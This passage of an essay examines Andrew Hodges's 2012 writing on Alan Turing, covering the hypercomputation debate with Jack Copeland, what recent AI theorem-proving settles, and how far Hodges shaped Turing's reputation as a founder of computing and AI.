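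In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) defended his sentence by citing Alonzo Church's review of Turing's 1936 paper. Church, the logician who supervised Turing's doctorate, described a computable sequence as one that a machine "occupying a finite space and with working parts of finite size" could write down. He treated the human calculator as one example of such a machine, and he repeated the description in 1940, when he knew about oracles. But in a later paper Hodges concedes part of Copeland's case, calling Church's summary "curiously inaccurate" because Turing had based his definition on a person and set no conditions on the size of machines. Copeland is therefore right about what Turing argued in 1936. The review is still good evidence that people close to Turing drew no sharp line between human calculators and machines, and Hodges found no sign that Turing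 objected to it.

Hodges credited Copeland with publishing Turing's 1951 broadcast and noticing its sentence about quantum mechanics. Copeland connected that sentence with oracles, but Hodges replied that the broadcast does not mention them and that Turing was asking whether anyone could predict the brain's behaviour at all. Hodges also agreed with Copeland that nobody should assume, without investigating, that the physical world is computable.

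The two sides are now close on that point. *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a later survey from Copeland's side, concludes that there is "not a shred of evidence" of uncomputable physics in the actual universe, but that it would be premature to rule it out. Its most realistic example of a machine beyond Turing's limit is a design by István Németi and colleagues. A computer on Earth runs for ever while an observer travels into a rotating black hole, and the entire endless computation takes a finite time by the observer's clock. Ord (2004), in *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*, quotes Martin Davis, a leading critic of hypercomputation, as also accepting that some unknown physical process might compute the uncomputable.

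### What later AI settles

When Scientific American reported on the essay in April 2012, its editor Michael Moyer gave his own view that "artificial intelligence remains a dream". He pointed out that people were still far better than computers at everyday tasks such as making sense of a scene. He also took Hodges's closing question to be partly about whether machines could surpass human abilities, but that is a separate question from whether all physics is computable. Machines could outdo people at every task even if some physics is uncomputable, provided that the tasks do not depend on it. They could also fall short even if all physics is computable, because nobody knew how to program them.

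AI has since made great progress in mathematics, the field from which Turing and Penrose took their examples. In 2026, AI systems proved major conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking programs confirmed some of the proofs line by line.

In one sense, a computer could always have found these proofs. A simple program can generate every possible string of symbols in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof. If a theorem has a proof, the program will eventually reach it, though for any interesting theorem the search would take far longer than the age of the universe. The program lacks a mathematician's sense of which ideas are worth trying. People usually call that sense intuition, and it is close to what Turing meant by initiative. The AI systems run on ordinary digital computers, so their success shows that a computable process can supply enough of this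 ability to solve problems that had defeated experts. This strongly supports Turing's view after 1945.

The AI proofs do not settle the argument about Gödel's theorem. In that argument, intuition means recognising a truth that a given set of rules cannot prove, whereas a proof that a checking program accepts stays within the program's rules. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) asks the related question of whether the way human mathematicians invent new methods of proof is always computable. No list of successes by people or machines can answer this question, because a program could simply contain any finite list of theorems or methods, which makes every such list computable. The AI proofs do make Penrose's conclusion less necessary, since they remove one reason to think that creative mathematics needs a special physical process.

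A computer's success at proving theorems is weak evidence about whether the brain's physical processes are computable. A computer that matches a mathematician's results need not work as the mathematician's brain does, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. Even if the brain uses some uncomputable process, a digital machine may have reached the same theorems by a different method.

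A physics question that no algorithm can answer in every case doesn't prove that nature does anything uncomputable either. In 2015 Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no algorithm, and therefore no AI program, can determine for every possible description of the forces between particles in a certain kind of material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But the proof uses highly artificial materials, and, as *The Church-Turing Thesis* points out, a computer might still simulate each physical process involved. Similarly, anyone can follow a Turing machine step by step, though no general method can determine whether it will ever stop. To find out whether nature does something uncomputable, physicists would need to know what happens in reduction, and Hodges wrote in the Stanford entry that they still had "no agreed or compelling theory" of when or how it occurs.

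## How far did Hodges shape Turing's reputation as a founder of AI?

Hodges's 1983 biography did much to make Turing famous, but mainly as a codebreaker, a computer pioneer and a gay man whom the state had persecuted. Turing's reputation in AI predated the book and depended less on Hodges, who in 2012 said much more about the computer than about AI.

### Why Turing was little known

In the February lecture Hodges compared the codebreakers of Bletchley Park with the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Both groups left pure research for war work. The bomb made the physicists famous at once, while the codebreaking, which Hodges thought had much more effect on the war, stayed secret for thirty years. The codebreaking was the first of Hodges's three hidden histories. Insiders began to reveal it in 1974, twenty years after Turing's death.

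The secrecy also hid the second history, the origin of the computer. Turing had been a pure mathematician in the 1930s, and outsiders could not explain how he came to design a computer in 1945. He was able to do so because he had spent six years working with codebreaking machinery and had built an electronic speech scrambler towards the end of the war.

The third history was Turing's life as a gay man, which earlier writers had thought it proper to leave out. Some of the evidence has disappeared. In the University of Oxford transcript, Hodges says he once saw a page of names of people Turing met in Athens in 1953. It had got mixed up with other papers at Britain's atomic weapons laboratory. The nuclear scientist who had the page later destroyed it, thinking it showed Turing in a terrible light.

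Secrecy was only part of the reason for Turing's obscurity. Newspapers wrote about his computer work in 1946 and 1949, and he spoke on the radio in 1951, but Hodges described him as self-effacing and his colleagues as happy to let him go unnoticed. Hodges's example was *Faster than Thought* (1953), which he called the first book on computers. It ridiculed Turing machines as "incomprehensible" and included a short piece by Turing explaining the universal machine, but no reader could have guessed that the idea was his. In the ERCIM keynote, Hodges held Turing partly responsible, because he published too few of his ideas and had little patience for the routine work of pressing his arguments.

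These explanations fit AI least well, because Turing's work on it was not classified. He published his 1950 paper under his own name in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, and the keynote says he "was not shy about explaining Artificial Intelligence in radio talks".

People were already writing about Turing's connection with AI before Hodges's biography came out in October and November 1983. The computer scientist Jonathan Bowen points out in *The Impact of Alan Turing: Formal Methods and Beyond* (2019) that *The Mighty Micro*, Christopher Evans's 1979 book about the computer revolution, has many index entries for Turing and the Turing test but none for the Turing machine. Donald Michie, who later became a leading AI researcher at Edinburgh, had discussed early ideas about problem-solving programs with Turing at Bletchley, so he did not depend on the biography for his knowledge of Turing's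 ideas about machines. In 1983 Michie founded an AI laboratory in Glasgow and named it the Turing Institute.

### The biography and the film

Reviewers of the centenary edition of Hodges's biography gave him much of the credit for Turing's wider fame. Michael Saler wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that Turing's rehabilitation was "largely the result" of the biography. James Sumner called Hodges "both agent and chronicler" of the change. Sumner added that calling Turing a figure in world history might have seemed grandiose in 1983 but was the mainstream view by 2012. Hodges reprints both reviews on his website, and an author would naturally choose favourable ones. But Thomas Haigh, a historian who thinks people exaggerate Turing's role in computing, also says that the biography started Turing's rise to broader fame.

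Bowen also calls the biography a turning point, though he says the change was not quick. His graph of how often the name "Alan Turing" appears in books digitised by Google rises steadily from the late 1970s, after the first revelations about Bletchley, with a sharp peak in 1983. The peak is weaker evidence of the biography's influence than it looks, because few other authors could have responded in print to a book published that autumn. The graph also counts every appearance of the name, so the biography itself may account for much of the peak.

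The book reached many people through Hugh Whitemore's 1986 play *Breaking the Code*, which was based on it and which the BBC filmed in 1996. In *Alan Turing in three words*, a repost of his review, Saler lists three other reasons why interest in Turing had grown by then: the release of wartime documents, the spread of computers into everyday life and the change in attitudes to homosexuality. These developments probably enlarged the biography's audience, and the biography gave that audience the only full account of Turing's life.

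By far the most prominent adaptation was *The Imitation Game*, the 2014 film with Benedict Cumberbatch as Turing. It won the Oscar for best adapted screenplay, according to *New International Editions of ALAN TURING*, a notice from Hodges's literary agents, Zeno Agency. CASTAC (2015), a blog on the anthropology of technology, said that far more people knew about Turing than before the centenary, and that 2014 was probably the peak. It also complained that the film credited Turing with "every single collective achievement", including the whole of British codebreaking and the invention of the modern computer. Hodges had been more careful in the February lecture, acknowledging important contributions to the bombe by the engineers and a fellow mathematician. Although the film takes its title from Turing's 1950 paper, it is mainly about Enigma.

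The campaign over Turing's conviction brought more publicity. In 2009, after a petition by the computer scientist John Graham-Cumming, the prime minister, Gordon Brown, apologised for Turing's treatment. A second petition asked for a pardon, but the government refused in 2012, saying Turing had been "properly convicted". Hodges wrote in the ERCIM keynote that there had been "much agitation" to adjust the conviction, but that it was unfortunately "an immutable historical fact". The Queen granted a pardon on 24 December 2013, citing Turing's war work, and a 2017 law extended pardons to other men convicted of similar offences. Communications of the ACM's *The Alan Turing Year Leaves a Rich Legacy* (2013) reports that many people involved in the Turing Year found the debate a distraction, though the coverage raised his profile.

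### The talks and essays of 2012

Any effect of what Hodges said and wrote in 2012 is much harder to find. Even the effect of the whole Turing Year is uncertain. Three days after the centenary, Schaeffer (2012) still described Turing's name as "generally unknown to the wider public" in *Careful, Now*, a post for the Oxford Internet Institute. Christos Papadimitriou, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM the following year that he saw "fewer blank faces" when he mentioned Turing. Leslie Valiant of Harvard, who had spoken at several of the events, thought that the year might have made Turing better known but that Turing's influence had already become obvious over the previous decade.

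Hodges's Science essay drew the clearest response of any of his own contributions. Scientific American reported his view that Turing's greatest contribution was to define what is computable, which put the theory of computation ahead of AI. The essay also drew a letter of protest, again about computers. There is no sign that Hodges's lectures changed what newspapers or AI researchers thought of Turing, though they may have impressed the people who heard them.

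Meanwhile, others were calling Turing a founder of AI because of his 1950 paper in *Mind*. *Nature* had done so in its February editorial, and the institutes that hosted Hodges at Berkeley in September called Turing the father of artificial intelligence. Scientific American's *How Alan Turing Invented the Computer Age* (2012) credited him with inventing both the computer and AI. For the centenary, the BBC commissioned an essay on the Turing test as the experiment that "shaped artificial intelligence". In *temporary open season on turing*, a message to a futurist discussion list, Sandberg (2012) argued that Turing "created the field of AI for real" with the *Mind* paper. An archived Wikipedia page from 2 January 2013 described Turing as "widely considered to be the father of computer science and artificial intelligence".

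### What Hodges called Turing

Hodges opened the February lecture by calling Turing the founder of computer science and "essentially the inventor of the computer", rather than a founder of AI. He spent several minutes defending those two titles but only a few sentences on AI, although he said that Turing was always most interested in "what we now call artificial intelligence". The abstract of the *IEEE Spectrum* column does not mention AI. The passages that reviewers quoted from the centenary preface are about search engines and public recognition, such as a 2011 speech in which Barack Obama named Turing alongside Newton and Darwin.

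Hodges was more direct about AI elsewhere. At the start of his Stanford entry, he writes that Turing's work can be regarded as "the foundation of computer science and of the artificial ...". An early British paperback of the biography was titled *Alan Turing: The Enigma of Intelligence*. In describing Hodges's short book *Turing*, the publisher calls Turing's thesis that computers could perform all the operations of the mind "the cornerstone of modern Artificial Intelligence".

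The biography also helped the case for Turing as a founder of AI by showing what he had wanted a computer for. Gonit Sora's *Pushing Back the Incomputable*, an essay on Turing's main ideas, cites Hodges as reporting that Turing spoke in 1944 of "building a brain". Turing was talking to Donald Bayley, a young engineer who worked with him on the speech scrambler and later gave Hodges an interview. If Bayley remembered correctly, Turing was thinking about machine intelligence before he designed the ACE, so the 1950 paper was not an afterthought.

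Some of the praise for Turing's AI work in the biography came from Douglas Hofstadter rather than Hodges. Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist already well known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, reviewed the book in the *New York Times* in 1983, and Hodges says the review was very important in attracting attention to it. The 2014 edition reprints the review as a foreword, in which Hofstadter describes Turing as "in large part responsible" for the concept of computers and for a clear vision of the possibility of computer minds.

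### The case against a single founder

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher in Switzerland, wrote the letter of protest. He had already written to *Nature* in March about the praise for Turing. In *Turing in Context* (Schmidhuber, 2012), published in *Science* on 29 June, he objected to Hodges's statement that Turing had designed "a first digital computer" in 1945. Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, had applied for a patent on a general computer in 1936 and had a working machine by 1941. Schmidhuber also argued that Gödel had found the fundamental limits of mathematics and proof in 1931, and that Turing and Church "merely reformulated" his work.

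Hodges's printed reply makes a strong case about Gödel. Turing cited Gödel first in his 1936 paper, but went on to answer Hilbert's question, which Gödel's work had left open, with an original analysis of what computing is. Gödel's own opinion supports Hodges. Vardi (2013) notes in *Who Begat Computing?* that Gödel found Church's earlier definition of computability "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and that Turing's analysis led to the definition now in use.

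Hodges's reply is weaker on Zuse. He pointed out that historians debating whether Zuse's machines were truly general ask whether the machines could simulate any Turing machine. This shows that Turing supplied the standard for generality, but Zuse could build a computer without knowing that standard. Hodges did not defend the words "a first digital computer", and Zuse still has priority in hardware.

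Haigh (2014) makes the fullest argument against calling Turing the inventor of the computer, in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer*. He writes that the modern computers under construction in the late 1940s all took their basic design from a 1945 report on a planned American machine, the EDVAC. The report, which carried the name of the mathematician John von Neumann, described a large memory whose numbered locations held both data and instructions. Each instruction was a code for an operation followed by the location to use. Turing's 1936 paper has neither numbered locations nor instructions of this kind. It shows one machine imitating another, but never describes a machine altering its own instructions. Turing wrote his ACE proposal after reading von Neumann's report. Haigh believes the report would have been practically the same if Turing had never published his 1936 paper.

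Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland, Hodges's opponent over hypercomputation, argue that the fundamental idea in the report was Turing's and that von Neumann repeatedly said so. Bowen quotes von Neumann's colleague Stan Frankel, who recalled that von Neumann had urged him to study the 1936 paper in about 1943 or 1944. Haigh accepts that von Neumann knew the paper, but objects that Copeland often relies on memories recorded many years later. Frankel's account has the same weakness. Von Neumann could also have admired Turing's theory without taking the EDVAC's design from it.

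In his reply to Schmidhuber, Hodges based much of his case for Turing's practical importance on the ACE and its plan for software. The plan is good evidence of Turing's foresight but not of his influence, since nobody really followed it up. The description "essentially the inventor of the computer" is stronger than the record supports.

*Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* (Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol, 2015) examines who benefited from such claims. It compares Turing with Carl Friedrich Gauss, whom nineteenth-century German reformers promoted as the model mathematician to support their own plans for mathematics. In the 1950s a few leading members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American professional society, wanted a theory that would raise programming's standing, and they found one in Turing's universal machine. The ACM gave its first Turing Award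 in 1966, although most people in computing knew little about Turing. An official had also suggested naming the prize after von Neumann.

A second, much larger wave of recognition began with disclosures in the 1970s about Turing's wartime work and continued with Hodges's biography. It peaked in 2012, when the celebrations encouraged the belief that Turing had invented both the computer and AI. Bullynck and colleagues attribute much of the drive behind the Turing Year to theorists, many of whom assume that theory comes before practice and so the 1936 paper must have produced the computer.

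This criticism applies only partly to Hodges. He told *Science* that Turing's theoretical understanding was the basis of the ACE design, which is the assumption they describe. But he also insisted in the keynote that it was wrong to picture Turing as a "dreaming theorist", and they cite his biography of Turing as evidence of how varied Turing's work was.

The critics dispute Turing's place in AI much less. Vardi, who edited the ACM's magazine and feared that the centenary had turned into "hagiography", still calls the 1950 paper the first deep philosophical investigation of whether AI is possible, and credits Turing with putting the question of general machine intelligence "squarely on the table". But he points out that the philosopher Charles Peirce was asking in 1887 how much thinking a machine could do, and he considers the Turing test "rather under-influential" in the history of AI.

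Turing did not organise the field, which the American computer scientist John McCarthy named in the mid-1950s, after Turing's death. To show Turing's influence, historians need to identify particular people who took up his ideas, a standard that Dijkstra's Cry's *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy* sets for all claims about his legacy. Michie meets this standard because, after his wartime talks with Turing, he built an early machine-learning system that learned to play noughts and crosses. He did so in the early 1960s, some twenty years before Hodges's biography.
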